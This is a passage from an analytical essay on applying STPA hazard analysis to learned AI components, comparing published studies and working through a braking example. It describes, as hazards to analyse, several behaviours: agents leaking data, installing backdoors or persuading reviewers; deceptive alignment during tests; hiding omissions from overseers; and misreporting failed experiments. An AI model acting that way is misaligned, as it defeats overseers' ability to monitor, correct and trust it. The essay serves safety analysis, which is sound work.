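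For data preparation, the controllers are a "responsible ML team" that sets requirements for the dataset, a product team that builds the model, and an automated filter. In one unsafe control action, the responsible ML team delivers its filtering requirements too late. In another, the product team's filter for non-English text removes so much data that little is left. The hazards are that the dataset contains low-quality text-image pairs, contains harmful content, or lacks diverse representation.

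For a model that learns by imitation, the dataset plays much the same role as a reward function, although none of these hazards is described in terms of an objective. Training scores the model on how closely it matches the examples. If the examples contain demeaning stereotypes, a model that imitates them perfectly will reproduce the stereotypes, so that hazard is goal-related. Excluding data can instead leave the model without information it needs. Rismani and colleagues point out that a language filter may remove new English words, which often come from marginalized groups. The model then doesn't learn those words, and better information would fix the problem. Rismani and colleagues don't need to separate the two cases, since both lead back to the filter, but the two cases require different repairs.

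The study also gives an example of broken evaluation feedback. In the finished product, one filter checks the user's text and another checks the generated image. The responsible team designs both filters. The product team fine-tunes the image model but does not see the filters' results, so it doesn't learn what the model gets wrong. An analyst who diagrammed only the finished product would have had no reason to notice the missing feedback, because the diagram would not include the product team.

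Even so, most of the training process falls between two stages of the analysis. The first stage ends when the dataset is ready for model development, and the next begins when the team already has a model and is fitting it into a product. Rismani and colleagues say they chose the stages with the most available information, and they recommend that others analyze how developers evaluate a model and design its architecture. The choice of training objective also falls between the two stages, but they do not mention it.

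### The developer in the medical cases

The process-oriented guideline by Rismani and colleagues fills that gap for its two medical systems, the sepsis warning model and the insulin doser, and reuses the image generator as its third case. It has three control structures for each system. Five of the nine concern development or integration:

| Control structure | Main human controllers | What they control | UCAs | Entry closest to a wrong objective |
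|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, data | Data collection team, database manager, data processing team | The dataset | 9 | Data that exists only because physicians already suspected infection |
| Sepsis, model development | Data scientist or model team | Model selection, tuning and simulated use | 12 | Tuning for overall accuracy over clinical priorities |
| Insulin, design | Developer | The dosing agent's design | No total | A reward that favors short-term drops in glucose |
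| Image, data | Responsible ML team, product team | Filters and the dataset | 22 | Harmful content in the dataset |
| Image, integration | Responsible ML team, product team | The image model and its filters | 16 | Images that do not match the prompt |

The 2023 study calls the image model an automated controller, while the main text of the guideline calls it a controlled process. STPA allows either, and a component can be both. The choice makes little difference when looking for a wrong goal, because neither version describes the goal the model learned.

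The insulin design analysis comes closest to modeling the full training loop. The developer specifies the reward function, builds the training environment, selects what the agent can observe, tunes the training and decides when and how to evaluate the result, and a doctor gives the developer feedback. Besides the badly designed reward, the loss scenarios include evaluating the model too early and training it in an environment that leaves out underrepresented patients. Rismani and colleagues attribute many of the scenarios to missing clinical feedback, biased assumptions about patients and insufficient validation.

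An analyst who finds that the reward was wrong can therefore also ask why nobody corrected it. Perhaps the developer never asked a doctor whether a fast drop in glucose was desirable, or asked only after training had finished. A company could address either problem by requiring a doctor to approve the reward function before training starts.

Work on development since 2024 is uneven. Kou and colleagues' 2025 highway study lists a preference for speed over safe merging as an unsafe action of training. Barrett and colleagues name six phases in the life of an AI system, from design to decommissioning, but analyze mainly its operation. They credit Elif Ayvali's *Beyond Alignment* (March 2025) with demonstrating the use of STPA during AI development. They mention that work only briefly and do not say who its controllers are or whether it treats the training objective as a possible cause of harm.

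### A correct reward and a different goal

Developers may not determine what the component pursues, though all of this assumes that they do. The guideline says that developers have control over data and design choices "but not over what a model learns", and the people Rismani and colleagues consulted reported limited insight into, and control over, what their models had learned internally.

In the care home, for example, suppose the developers correct the reward function so that it penalizes every cold, occupied room. People in their simulated buildings always have a light on, so a policy that heats only lit rooms gets the same perfect score as one that heats occupied rooms. If training happens to produce the policy that heats lit rooms, residents who sleep in the dark will be cold, even though the reward function describes exactly what the home wants and the training run applied it correctly.

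As with the silent residents, this may be a false belief or a wrong goal, depending on how the policy would respond to a true report that the dark room is occupied. In either case, an analyst who checks only whether the developer wrote a good reward function will miss the problem.

Defenders of the developer-as-controller approach can answer that controllers rarely command the inside of a process. A thermostat cannot control the drafts in a room, but it measures the temperature and corrects for them. Developers can likewise test the policy, see that dark rooms stay cold, and retrain it or refuse to release it. The UCA then concerns a later decision: "Developer releases the policy when tests have not included an occupied room with the lights off." The matching requirement is to vary light and occupancy separately in the tests, which developers can do without working out what objective the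 network has learned.

This is a good answer, and it explains why evaluation has to be on the diagram along with the reward function, but the published analyses only partly support it. DeepSTPA has an evaluation stage, but none of its five UCAs concerns evaluation. One of its loss scenarios is that the model generalizes poorly, meaning it performs badly in situations outside its training, but DeepSTPA uses this scenario to explain inaccurate value estimates. A policy can generalize its skill well, heating every lit room in a new building to exactly the right temperature, and still have learned the wrong goal. The sepsis development analysis gives evaluation more weight, since three of its five hazards are inadequate evaluation of performance, of interpretability, and of privacy and fairness.

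The kind of evaluation also matters. To catch a bad reward function, testers need a measure independent of it, such as thermometers in the bedrooms instead of a count of complaints. To catch the policy that heats lit rooms, they also need to test it in new situations, because it keeps every bedroom warm as long as the tests resemble the training. The insulin design analysis defines its hazards, in simulation, as doses larger or smaller than the patient needs. If the simulation calculated need by the same formula as the reward, the agent would pass. If it included only the patients used in training, a policy that had learned something specific to those patients would also pass.

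A control structure shows who runs the tests and who sees the results, but it does not list the features that happened to coincide in training, such as the lights in the heating example, so someone also has to think of those. The sepsis study suggests that people who know the setting can find some of them. One hazard in its data analysis is that the dataset contains information that exists only because a physician already suspected an infection, as an order for a blood test might. A model could learn to repeat the physician's suspicion, although it is meant to give a warning before anyone suspects an infection. It could then fail in use even if all the labels were correct. For a model that only estimates risk, this is a prediction failure rather than a wrongly learned goal, but it has the same origin as the policy that heats lit rooms. Rismani and colleagues found it with a diagram of people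 and data.

In the training loop, evaluation also gives developers less reliable feedback if the component behaves differently during tests. Barrett and colleagues include this possibility in their table of loss scenarios, where one reason for an unsafe decision to deploy an AI system is that the system appears compliant while acting independently of control. More tests of the same kind would not necessarily correct the feedback, because the system could appear compliant in those too.

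## Frontier AI studies that place the agent's intent outside the controller

Some studies of frontier AI leave out the training loop but still allow for an agent that pursues the wrong thing. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius starts from a threat model (a set of assumptions about who may cause harm and how) in which the agent may be working against the company that uses it. Barrett and colleagues instead draw the AI as part of the controlled process, so the people in charge may misjudge its goals. Analysts using either approach don't have to describe a goal inside the agent's controller box, but they look for different causes depending on which they use.

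### Threat model, controlled process and environment

Both studies place the agent's intent outside the controller, which is not the same as placing it in the environment as STPA defines that word. The *STPA Handbook* advises analysts to draw the system boundary around the parts over which the designers have some control, and everything outside that boundary is the environment. For a nuclear plant, the wind is part of the environment, while a release of radioactive material is a state of the system. Analysts assume that the wind will blow toward the nearest city because nobody at the plant can change it.

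In the care home with the learned heating controller, the weather is part of the environment. The controller is not, because the home chose it and can replace it. The three places for a source of trouble lead analysts to ask different questions:

| Place | In the care home | What analysts ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Analysts assume that the controller may leave any room cold | How can staff keep residents warm anyway? |
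| Controlled process | The manager wrongly believes that the controller heats every occupied room | Why is she wrong, and what would correct her? |
| Environment | A hard frost arrives | Can the home cope with the worst frost? |

An AI company that trains its own agent has at least some influence over what the agent pursues, so by the Handbook's test the agent's goal belongs inside the system boundary. Analysts who fix the agent's intent in the threat model assume the worst and plan around it, as they would with the weather, but the company has no influence over the weather.

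### An agent labeled untrusted

Mylius analyzes a language-model agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and has access to valuable code. The scenario and its threat model come from other researchers' sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Those researchers work on AI control, the design of safeguards that should hold even if a model is trying to deceive its users. Nobody in the scenario knows whether the agent is trustworthy, and Mylius proceeds as if it might not be.

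The assumption appears in the list of entities, before he draws any control structure. He lists 14 entities, all inside the system boundary except the internet. One is the "Untrusted Agent", and another is a "trusted" model, which he notes is less capable and cannot scheme. In most STPA diagrams, a controller's name describes its job, as "autobrake controller" does. Here the name also includes a judgment about the component's character, which he never revisits in the later steps.

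Mylius takes 18 hazards from the threat model and prints four, all of them actions by the agent: sending sensitive data to outsiders, opening unauthorized communication channels, embedding sensitive data in its outputs, and installing backdoors. The *STPA Handbook* suggests listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and advises against naming a component in a hazard, as "brake failure" does. A version that names no component might be "Sensitive data reaches people outside the company without permission." This would also cover leaks caused by an engineer who sends code to a friend or by a badly configured server.

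The narrower wording may be deliberate, since the analysis covers one threat and a company that already has specific fears may want each of them listed. But analysts who begin with "the agent transmits sensitive data" are less likely to notice a leak that doesn't involve the agent.

The same wording is neutral about motive. An agent that posts confidential code on a public forum to get help with a bug has transmitted sensitive data, and so has one that set out to steal the code. The notes beside the hazards are less neutral because they refer to "covert" connections and "attempts", which imply intent.

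In Mylius's control structure, the agent both receives control actions and issues its own, such as requesting data from the company's file storage. Mylius asks how this request could be unsafe in each of STPA's four ways, as he does for the human controllers' actions. Carlucci and colleagues later also had their coding agent both receive and issue control actions.

In this analysis, the agent's actions that can be unsafe include both ordinary and suspicious behavior. The agent may not request data it needs, which slows the research. It may keep its access for longer than the task requires, or use the storage for a purpose the designers did not intend. An analyst could therefore ask about the beliefs and goals behind these actions, as for any other controller.

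### Four scenarios and whose beliefs are wrong

The four loss scenarios that Mylius works out do not go on to ask this. He picked them to show a range of causes and does not claim that they are the most important. Each includes at least one flawed belief:

| What goes wrong | Who has the flawed belief | What they believe |
|---|---|---|
| Staff delay a shutdown because of commercial pressure | The safety team | Closer monitoring will be enough |
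| A software bug leaves an operation incomplete | The software around the agent | The operation succeeded |
| A human reviewer approves work that deserved rejection | The designers, by implication | Reviewers will resist persuasion, and the agent will not attempt it |
| The agent uses file storage for an unintended purpose | The designers | The agent will use files only for its task |

The file-storage scenario is the most revealing because the unsafe action is the agent's own. In an ordinary STPA, the analyst would look for causes in the agent's process model or control algorithm. Mylius instead lists weak checks, loose permissions and the designers' mistaken assumption. These causes explain why nobody prevented the action but not why the agent would take it, because the threat model already assumes a reason.

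The goals he lists as causes belong to people. For the delayed shutdown, he lists "Conflicting Goals" between fast research and security, security staff who lack the authority to insist, and managers who underestimate the damage. These entries are useful because testing the model would not reveal a weak security department. But the same column could also have included an entry such as "Training rewarded the agent for finishing experiments by any available means", and it does not.

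The study's scope makes such an entry unlikely. Mylius covers only the deployment phase and assumes that two teams of developers designed and tested the safeguards beforehand, and his diagram includes nobody who trains the agent. He sorts his examples of causal factors into human, organizational, operational, technical and feedback factors. A badly chosen reward could count as technical, but his example of a technical factor is a software bug.

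### People in charge of a system that contains an AI

Barrett and colleagues aim to clarify the phrase "loss of control", which writers use for anything from today's hard-to-control software to the end of human authority. They start with the simplest control loop, in which a human controls a system that contains an AI. For each part of the loop, they list ways control could fail, in a table meant to prompt analysts writing loss scenarios.

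One part of the table concerns the controller's process model, meaning what the person believes about the AI. Barrett and colleagues describe six ways in which it can be wrong. The person may think the AI more capable than it is, or less capable, or may miss that its surroundings have changed since training. The remaining three concern its goals:

- Outer misalignment means that the trained objective is wrong. The developers wanted X, but the reward function scores something slightly different, X′. Their tests cannot tell the two apart, so the controller assumes that they are the same.
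- Inner misalignment means that the model learned another goal. The controller believes that the AI pursues X, but training produced a model that pursues Y, and the evaluation before release did not reveal it.
- Deceptive alignment means that the AI behaves as intended during evaluation while holding a different objective. The controller takes the good results as proof that the goal is right.

The care home already illustrates two of these. When the reward counts complaints, X is warm rooms and X′ is few complaints and a low fuel bill. Both objectives would get the same score in a test building where residents always complain. In the other example, the reward correctly described warm rooms, but the policy learned to heat only lit ones. This is inner misalignment if the policy would leave a dark room unheated even after a true report that someone was asleep there. Deceptive alignment has no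 counterpart in the home, because a heating policy does not detect when engineers are testing it.

In all three entries, the analyst records a person's false belief as the flaw, and correcting that belief does not change the AI. Suppose the manager of the care home learns that the controller underheats the rooms of residents who never complain. Her process model is now accurate, and she can heat the rooms by hand or demand a retrained controller, but the existing controller still behaves as before. The entries therefore explain well why someone keeps an AI running when it should be stopped, but they explain little about how it came to need stopping.

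The sample entry that Barrett and colleagues use to introduce their table treats two problems as one. In it, the AI has goals that its designer did not intend, and it obeys only commands that do not interfere with those goals. They classify this as a person's failure to shut the AI down, caused by a faulty process model. But if the AI ignores commands, a person who understood it perfectly and pressed the switch at the right moment would also fail. Thomas's scheme classifies a command that nobody gives separately from one that the process receives but does not follow, and better information for the operator solves only the first problem.

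This entry is also tagged "outer misalignment", although an AI can have unintended goals even after training on a good reward function. An analyst who follows the tag would look for a fault in the reward function, which may not have one.

Barrett and colleagues give a separate list for the controlled process, with four scenarios in which the AI does not carry out a command. In three of them, the AI's goals or priorities differ from the intended ones. In the other, the AI shares the designers' objective and refuses because the command would cause harm. All four can look the same to the person who gave the command, so an analyst who treated every refusal as evidence of a bad goal would also try to correct the AI that was right to refuse.

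### Misalignment in a framework that leaves out alignment

Barrett and colleagues write that the framework does "not attempt to address loss of control concerns such as alignment", but three of their entries are named after alignment problems.

The two can be reconciled up to a point. Barrett and colleagues say that their purpose is to reason about control, assuming that such AI systems exist. Similarly, a fire-safety engineer lists arson among the causes of fire and designs the exits accordingly, without studying why people set fires. On this reading, operators should be ready for misalignment, while others are responsible for preventing it.

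Other parts of the paper fit this reading less well. Barrett and colleagues present their sample entry both from effect to cause and from cause to effect. The version that starts from causes is meant to help people design mitigations, including ones that stop a cause "from ever arising". For outer misalignment, that would mean alignment work, either writing a better reward function or devising tests on which X and X′ give different results.

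The paper's focus on operation makes this harder. By the time an AI is in use, its developers have usually chosen the reward and finished most of the training. Barrett and colleagues add that more direct ways of examining a model, such as studying its internal workings or testing it for deception, are better suited to development. The operator in their loop can thus be wrong about the AI's goal, but the feedback mostly concerns what the AI does. An analyst could fix this by adding an arrow from the developers to the operator for the reward function and the test results that led to the release. The paper leaves interactions between life-cycle phases to future work.

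*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, focuses on the operator's side. It proposes that anyone who decides on a deployment should state in writing that they understand it well enough, so that others can challenge the claim. The decision-maker would have to explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the main parts of the case, and record what remains unclear. The team tried the idea on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent and worries that the agent may scheme. They wrote tests for the decision-maker, but nobody has taken them yet.

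With this, an auditor could check whether the controller has a faulty process model, which STPA alone does not allow. But the 2026 paper also notes that developers do not currently provide safety cases for the general-purpose models they sell. A customer may run every test and still be unable to find out what the model was trained to pursue, though she can decline to deploy it.

### Watching chats for bomb threats

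Barrett and colleagues illustrate their 2025 framework with a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read terrorism suspects' chats. The agent flags conversations in which someone seems to be planning a bombing, and human intelligence officers follow up. Other people oversee the agent and can retrain it, change its instructions, adjust its sensitivity to particular terms or take it out of service. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified bombing threat.

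All the unsafe control actions belong to the human overseers. They may leave an inadequate agent in place, act too late, change the agent when it was working well, or put it back into service in the mistaken belief that it is safe. Because the agent is part of the controlled process, the hazard covers a missed flag by the agent, and the analysis loses little by leaving it out of the unsafe control actions.

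The example has 13 loss scenarios: five about the overseers, one about delays in carrying out their decisions, six about the agent and one about false feedback. In the clearest of the six agent scenarios, developers trained the agent to place a high value on privacy, and in operation it does not flag conversations when a flag would identify the people involved. The agent could interpret every euphemism and predict the attack correctly, yet still not flag the conversation. The hazard therefore comes from the agent's goal, which Barrett and colleagues trace to its training. The developers' mistake is believable because training for privacy is sensible in most other products.

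Another scenario combines a wrong goal with a false belief. The agent develops its own goal of learning as much as it can. It reads widely, absorbs misinformation and decides that a certain group is harmless whatever its members write. The agent then misses a threat because of this false belief, and accurate information might have led it to flag the threat. But the agent also hides the omission from the people who check its work, which the false belief does not explain. An analyst would need one requirement for what the agent reads and another for the concealment.

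In a contrasting scenario, the agent's goal is fine, but the overseers misunderstand its reasons. They order it to flag every use of a particular term. The agent works out that this would overwhelm the staff with false alarms, so it doesn't flag the term. The overseers take this for disobedience and force it to comply, which makes it more likely that someone will overlook a real threat.

The overseers learn about the agent by sampling flagged and unflagged conversations and by comparing its flags with threats they hear of from other sources. Sampling is a weak check on rare events. If one unflagged conversation in 10,000 contained a threat, a random sample of 500 would include one only about 5 percent of the time. Overseers could therefore go on trusting an agent for a long time even though it puts privacy first, without the agent deceiving them.

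Barrett and colleagues report that the framework was straightforward to apply and that many rows of the general table fitted the case. They end their example with the loss scenarios and derive no requirements from them. For the privacy scenario, one requirement might be to test the agent on threatening conversations in which a flag would identify someone, which would correct the overseers' belief. Another might be to retrain the agent for this job, which would change the goal. These overseers could meet both requirements because they can order retraining.

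### Safeguards around an unreliable model

Analysts can also look outside the model for safety without mentioning intent. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) treats a machine-learning model as an inherently "unreliable" module that may fail to follow instructions or output made-up facts, so safety has to come from what surrounds it, such as automated checks, monitoring and human oversight.

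Their example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help list 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. They designed controllers for three of these: poor personalization, a lack of monitoring, and no way for users to withdraw consent. The control action they examined most closely is data scientists changing the model's version or instructions. In the loss scenarios, the data scientists trust a new version too readily or have more data than they can review. The resulting procedures include automated alerts and a monthly check-in with the person who watches the dashboard.

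"Unreliable" works like a threat model in which the AI makes mistakes rather than deliberately causing harm. That fits a chatbot that gets trails wrong, but it fits less well if the chatbot is good at something it should not be doing. One of the 50 hazards is that the system recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas. A model tuned on users' ratings might identify such an area correctly and recommend it anyway because visitors love it. Making that model more reliable would send more people there. Hong and colleagues did not select this hazard for further analysis, so they did not have to decide whether such a recommendation was a mistake or a preference.

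### Reasons to leave the motive unexplained

The best argument for the approach taken by Mylius and by Barrett and colleagues is that it lets analysts specify safeguards without guessing at the agent's goal. A bank does the same when it requires two signatures on a large payment without first finding out which clerks are tempted to steal. Analysts who leave the controller's box empty also avoid guessing at a goal. An analyst can write "the agent may leak data" or "the operator may misjudge the AI" without claiming anything about the model's inner workings.

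The requirements also apply to people who can carry them out. A company can give its security staff the authority to stop a deployment, which would address the delayed shutdown in Mylius's analysis. An intelligence agency can test its agent on harder conversations. A requirement that "the agent shall not be inclined to leak data" is reasonable, but nobody yet knows how to meet it with confidence.

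Mylius also accounts for the harm that suspicion can do. He includes lost research productivity among his six losses, and one of his unsafe control actions is shutting down the deployment when no data has leaked. For a company with valuable secrets, a few unnecessary interruptions are probably still better than a missed leak.

Barrett and colleagues add that analysts have already used STPA on systems whose controller knows less than what it controls, as a chief executive knows less than a company of thousands. They concede that AI may differ in its speed, how hard it optimizes and the scale on which it can deceive. The comparison supports drawing the control loop with a person at the top, but it does not show that the person will stay in control.

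A small example best shows the advantage of ignoring motive. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. In the paper's example, the agent moves a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment and names the treatment in its email to a colleague. The paper derives two requirements: notification emails must leave out private information unless the user permits it, and the agent must promptly tell everyone affected about a change. Software independent of the agent would enforce both.

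The agent might have named the treatment because it did not recognize the title as private, because its training rewarded full explanations, or because an attacker had planted an instruction. The rule about private information stops the email in each case, if somebody has labeled the information correctly. Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the system, using a program that searches possible sequences of events. The program soon found leaks without the rules. With the rules, it found none in the sequences it covered, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and tell people about the changes. Doshi and colleagues have not yet built the software to enforce the rules on real agents.

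### What happens to the origin of the intent

The calendar agent can follow both rules and still make a bad choice about which meeting to move. If its training penalized complaints, it might always move the meetings of junior staff, who rarely object, much as the heating policy neglected residents who didn't complain. Doshi and colleagues mention the rescheduling of high-priority meetings as a risk, but neither of their rules addresses it. An analyst who doesn't ask what the agent's training rewarded has little reason to examine whose meetings it moves.

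A threat model that fixes the agent's intent in advance has the same weakness on a larger scale, because a different wrong goal creates different hazards. Mylius's four published hazards concern leaks and backdoors. Suppose the company trained its research agent on approval from the scientists who read its reports, and the agent learned to describe failed experiments as successes. None of the four hazards would occur, because no data leaves the company and nobody tampers with the code, but the company could still make expensive decisions based on false results.

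Mylius expects the threat model to set the scope of the STPA analysis, and the resulting loss scenarios can then lead analysts to revise the threat model. This is sensible, but the scenarios can correct only the assumptions they cover. If none of them covers why the agent behaves as it does, the threat modelers learn nothing new about its goals and will probably assume the same ones next time.

A safety case can have the same gap. Mylius's template starts with the claim that a system is safe to deploy and works down through losses, hazards and unsafe control actions to loss scenarios and evidence. A company could complete every branch honestly, with good evidence that its safeguards work against an untrustworthy agent, without ever considering whether it could have trained an agent that needed less guarding.

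Barrett and colleagues get closer to the origin of the problem, since "the reward function is actually X′" identifies what went wrong in training. But they spend only half a sentence on it before moving on to the person who was misled. To go further, an analyst would have to ask who wrote the reward function, why the tests could not distinguish X from X′, and who could have noticed. Those questions concern developers, and the only people in the loop that Barrett and colleagues analyze in detail are operators. An operator who discovers the problem can switch the AI off, but if nobody asks the developers about the reward function, they could train the AI's successor on the same one.

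## One learned braking system modeled in four ways

The published studies analyze different systems, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation in their findings comes from how analysts modeled the learned component. This section therefore analyzes one system four times, modeling that component differently each time. The system is an invented emergency brake, simple enough that a short calculation shows exactly what is wrong with it.

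### A penalty of 100 instead of 1,000

The developer trained the brake's policy with a penalty of 100 for a collision and a penalty of 1 for braking needlessly, meaning when no collision would have happened anyway. Braking always prevents the collision. The policy estimates p, the probability of a collision if the car does not brake, and chooses the option with the lower expected penalty:

- Braking has an expected penalty of 1 × (1 − p), because it is needless unless a collision was coming.
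- Not braking has an expected penalty of 100 × p.

The policy therefore brakes only when 100p > 1 − p, which simplifies to p > 1/101, or about 1 percent. With the collision penalty of 1,000 that the designers wanted, the threshold would be 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent.

Suppose the car approaches a pedestrian standing at the curb and looking at her phone. One in 200 such pedestrians steps into the road, and the car can avoid hitting one who does only if it is already braking. The policy correctly estimates this probability, p, at 0.005.

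| Collision penalty | Expected penalty for braking | Expected penalty for not braking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (used in training) | 0.995 | 0.5 | Does not brake |
| 1,000 (wanted) | 0.995 | 5 | Brakes |

Over 200 such encounters, a car that never brakes hits one person on average, and a car that always brakes makes 199 needless stops. With a collision penalty of 100, the collision counts for less than those stops combined, but with a penalty of 1,000 it counts for about five times as much.

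Whether this hazard is goal-related depends on what "predicting correctly" means. If the policy could foresee which pedestrians would step out, it would brake only for them under either penalty. The example assumes that nobody can predict more precisely than a one-in-200 chance of stepping out, perhaps because the pedestrian has not yet decided to cross. Even with the best possible prediction, the car then does not brake, because of the weight that training gave to a collision.

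Researchers have built learned brakes with similar trade-offs. *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) presents the brake that Qi and colleagues later used for DeepSTPA. The brake's reward function balances the damage in an accident against getting out of danger quickly. *Autonomous Braking and Throttle System* (2020) states that the car must avoid a collision "at all costs", but its reward function gives a collision a finite penalty and also penalizes stopping too early. A policy that maximizes such a reward will leave some small risk of a collision to avoid stopping too early.

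A penalty that is ten times too small is also a realistic mistake. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated how much collision risk published reward functions for self-driving cars allow, by looking for the crash rate at which driving and staying parked would score equally. None of the nine functions they could assess required safer driving than their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the US, although one of the nine was for a racing game. Under seven of them, a trip that ended in a crash halfway scored higher than leaving the car parked.

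### Four analyses of the same brake

An analyst could model the braking system as an opaque controller, as a controller with an explicit process model, as the product of a training process, or as part of a process that a person supervises. In the last case, the supervisor is the safety manager of a company that runs a fleet of these cars, and she can keep the system in service, withdraw it or order retraining.

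| How the analyst draws the brake | Unsafe control action | Loss scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque controller | The brake controller does not brake when a pedestrian at the curb could step into the car's path | The inputs correctly show the pedestrian, and the controller sends no command, for reasons unknown | A separate system must slow the car in this situation |
| Explicit process model | The same | The controller correctly estimates the risk at 0.005 but brakes only above 1/101 | The controller must brake whenever the risk exceeds 1/1,001 |
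| Training process | The developer sets the collision penalty at 100 when the designers want 1,000 | The developer never calculates how much risk a penalty of 100 accepts | The developer must calculate this risk, and the designers must approve it before training |
| Supervised process | The manager keeps the brake in service when it does not brake for risks between 1/1,001 and 1/101 | The manager believes that the developer used a penalty of 1,000 | The manager must learn the actual penalty and test the brake at these risks |

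All four analyses can record the failure to brake. The diagram of the training process also includes the trained braking system, so the analyst can list that system's UCA next to the developer's. In the supervised process, the failure to brake is the context that makes the manager's decision unsafe.

It is easy to record because STPA is a worst-case method, so the analyst assumes the pedestrian steps out. But the same rule would flag a brake trained exactly as the designers wanted. If only one pedestrian in 2,000 stepped out, the risk would be 0.0005, and even a policy with a collision penalty of 1,000 would not brake. The list of UCAs therefore can't show whether the designers accepted a risk.

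Turning the UCA into a constraint doesn't settle this either. The *STPA Handbook* teaches analysts to invert each UCA, which gives "the controller must brake when a pedestrian at the curb could step into the car's path." A car that obeyed this literally would brake for almost everyone on the sidewalk, and the drivers behind might run into it, so the analyst would list needless braking as a UCA too. Somebody has to decide how many needless stops are acceptable to avoid one collision, and in this example the designers chose 1,000. An analyst who doesn't know that number can see the policy's behavior only as one possible compromise between the two hazards.

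### No false belief in the policy

If the controller is opaque, the analyst can't tell whether the policy missed the pedestrian, misjudged the risk or gave the collision too little weight. The separate system would protect the pedestrian in all three cases. But it needs its own limit, and engineers who copied that limit from the trained policy would copy the flaw. If they ask the designers what the limit should be, the answer may lead someone to notice that the penalty is wrong, even though nobody has examined the policy's internals.

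An analyst who draws the process model can list what the policy believes about the situation:

- A pedestrian is standing at the curb.
- The car will be unable to stop in time if it waits for her to step out.
- The risk of a collision without braking is 0.005.
- Braking now would prevent the collision.

Every item is true, so an analyst who looks only for false beliefs will find none and may leave the UCA without a cause. Assuming that there must be a false belief and writing "the controller underestimates the risk" would be worse, because the resulting requirement would call for a better estimate when the estimate is already right.

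More accurate estimates can make this brake more dangerous. If the policy had wrongly estimated the risk at 0.015, it would have braked, because 0.015 is above 1/101. Correcting the estimate to 0.005 would have stopped the car from braking for this pedestrian.

The mistaken diagnosis is easy to make because it fits the behavior perfectly. Suppose a second policy had the intended penalty of 1,000 but underestimated the odds of a collision tenfold. It would brake in the same situations as the first policy, since 1,000 times a tenth of the odds is the same as 100 times the odds. Engineers could not tell the two policies apart by watching the cars in traffic. If they could give both policies the true odds, only the second would start braking at the curb.

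Inspecting the network may not settle the question either, because the 2017 brake uses a deep Q-network, which estimates rewards and need not contain a separate estimate of the risk. For the pedestrian at the curb, such a network would ideally value braking at −0.995 and not braking at −0.5. An analyst who thought the penalty was 1,000 could read −0.5 as a risk of 0.0005 and conclude that the network underestimates the danger. The analyst could catch the error by also checking the value for braking, since −0.995 implies a risk of 0.005.

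STPA does give analysts a reason to look beyond the process model, because both the *STPA Handbook* and Thomas list the control algorithm as a separate cause. To examine the control algorithm, an analyst can present the policy with situations of known risk and record the risk at which it begins to brake. Nobody wrote down this threshold, which is 1/101, but the analyst can find the flaw by comparing it with 1/1,001.

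Even then, the analysis may end before it reaches the reward function. Thomas advises analysts to stop refining this kind of scenario at the controller's boundary, once they know which inputs would produce the unsafe action. For the brake, an analyst could correctly write "brakes only above 1/101" without asking who chose a penalty of 100. An engineer could then fix this car by moving the threshold, but the developer might reuse the penalty in the next model.

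### The developer's reasons and the manager's beliefs

An analyst who includes the training process in the diagram finds the penalty directly, because choosing it is one of the developer's control actions. The nearest UCA in DeepSTPA is "incomplete reward function design", which doesn't quite fit because this brake's reward function includes both things the designers care about but weights them wrongly. DeepSTPA's category for "wrong" actions fits better.

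The developer may have had a good reason for choosing 100. Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that a heavy collision penalty can stop a policy from learning, because a policy that still crashes frequently gets the best score by not driving. In the braking example, an untrained policy with a penalty of 1,000 might learn to brake for everyone and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy gets better. A plausible loss scenario is that the developer started at 100 for this reason and forgot to raise it.

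Tests might not have revealed the mistake. The two penalties lead to different decisions only when the risk is between 1/1,001 and 1/101. A test in which a child runs straight into the road has a risk close to 1, and a test on an empty street has a risk close to 0, so the brake would pass both. Testers who only counted collisions could also miss the problem. If they repeated the curb encounter 100 times, with a dummy that steps out one time in 200, they would have about a 61 percent chance of seeing no collisions. If they recorded whether the car braked, they would see the problem on the first run.

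This suggests requiring the developer to test situations inside the disputed range and record braking as well as collisions, which is more specific than "use the right penalty." But both that requirement and the comparison of penalties depend on someone having written down the designers' figure of 1,000. All eight research groups that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their reward functions had adjusted the functions by trial and error until the policy behaved satisfactorily. A developer who worked this way could arrive at 100 without having an intended value to compare it with.

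When the analyst draws the brake as part of a process that a manager supervises, a search for false beliefs finds one in the manager, who thinks the brake will stop the car for any risk above 1/1,001. This matches Barrett and colleagues' entry for outer misalignment. As in the care home, correcting the manager's belief would not change the learned controller, so the analyst also has to record the wrong penalty.

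### From Thomas's first scenario class to his fourth

The same failure to brake moves from Thomas's Class 1 to his Class 4 when the analyst models the policy as part of the controlled process instead of as the controller. For a missing action, Class 1 means that the controller doesn't give the command despite correct feedback, and Class 4 means that the process receives the command but doesn't respond.

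If the analyst treats the policy as the controller, the command is "brake." The cameras correctly show the pedestrian but the policy does not send the command, so the scenario is in Class 1. If the analyst treats the policy as part of the process, the command is "turn on emergency braking," and it comes from the manager. The car receives that command at the start of the trip but does not slow down at the curb, so the scenario is in Class 4. The car, the pedestrian and the penalty of 100 are the same in both analyses, which differ only in where the analyst draws the boundary and which command the analyst examines.

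The move matters because analysts look for different causes in each class. For Class 1, Thomas's list of causes starts with the controller's desired end states. His examples for Class 4 include a process that runs out of something or that doesn't respond to commands in a certain mode. The *STPA Handbook* adds low hydraulic pressure and a wet runway. An analyst who followed these examples would check the car's brake fluid and fault modes, find nothing wrong, and have no particular reason to ask about the reward. The Handbook does mention "errors or misbehaviors in the process", but that label could cover almost anything.

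In Class 4, the manager's command was already correct, so the remedy has to change the brake or add something around it.

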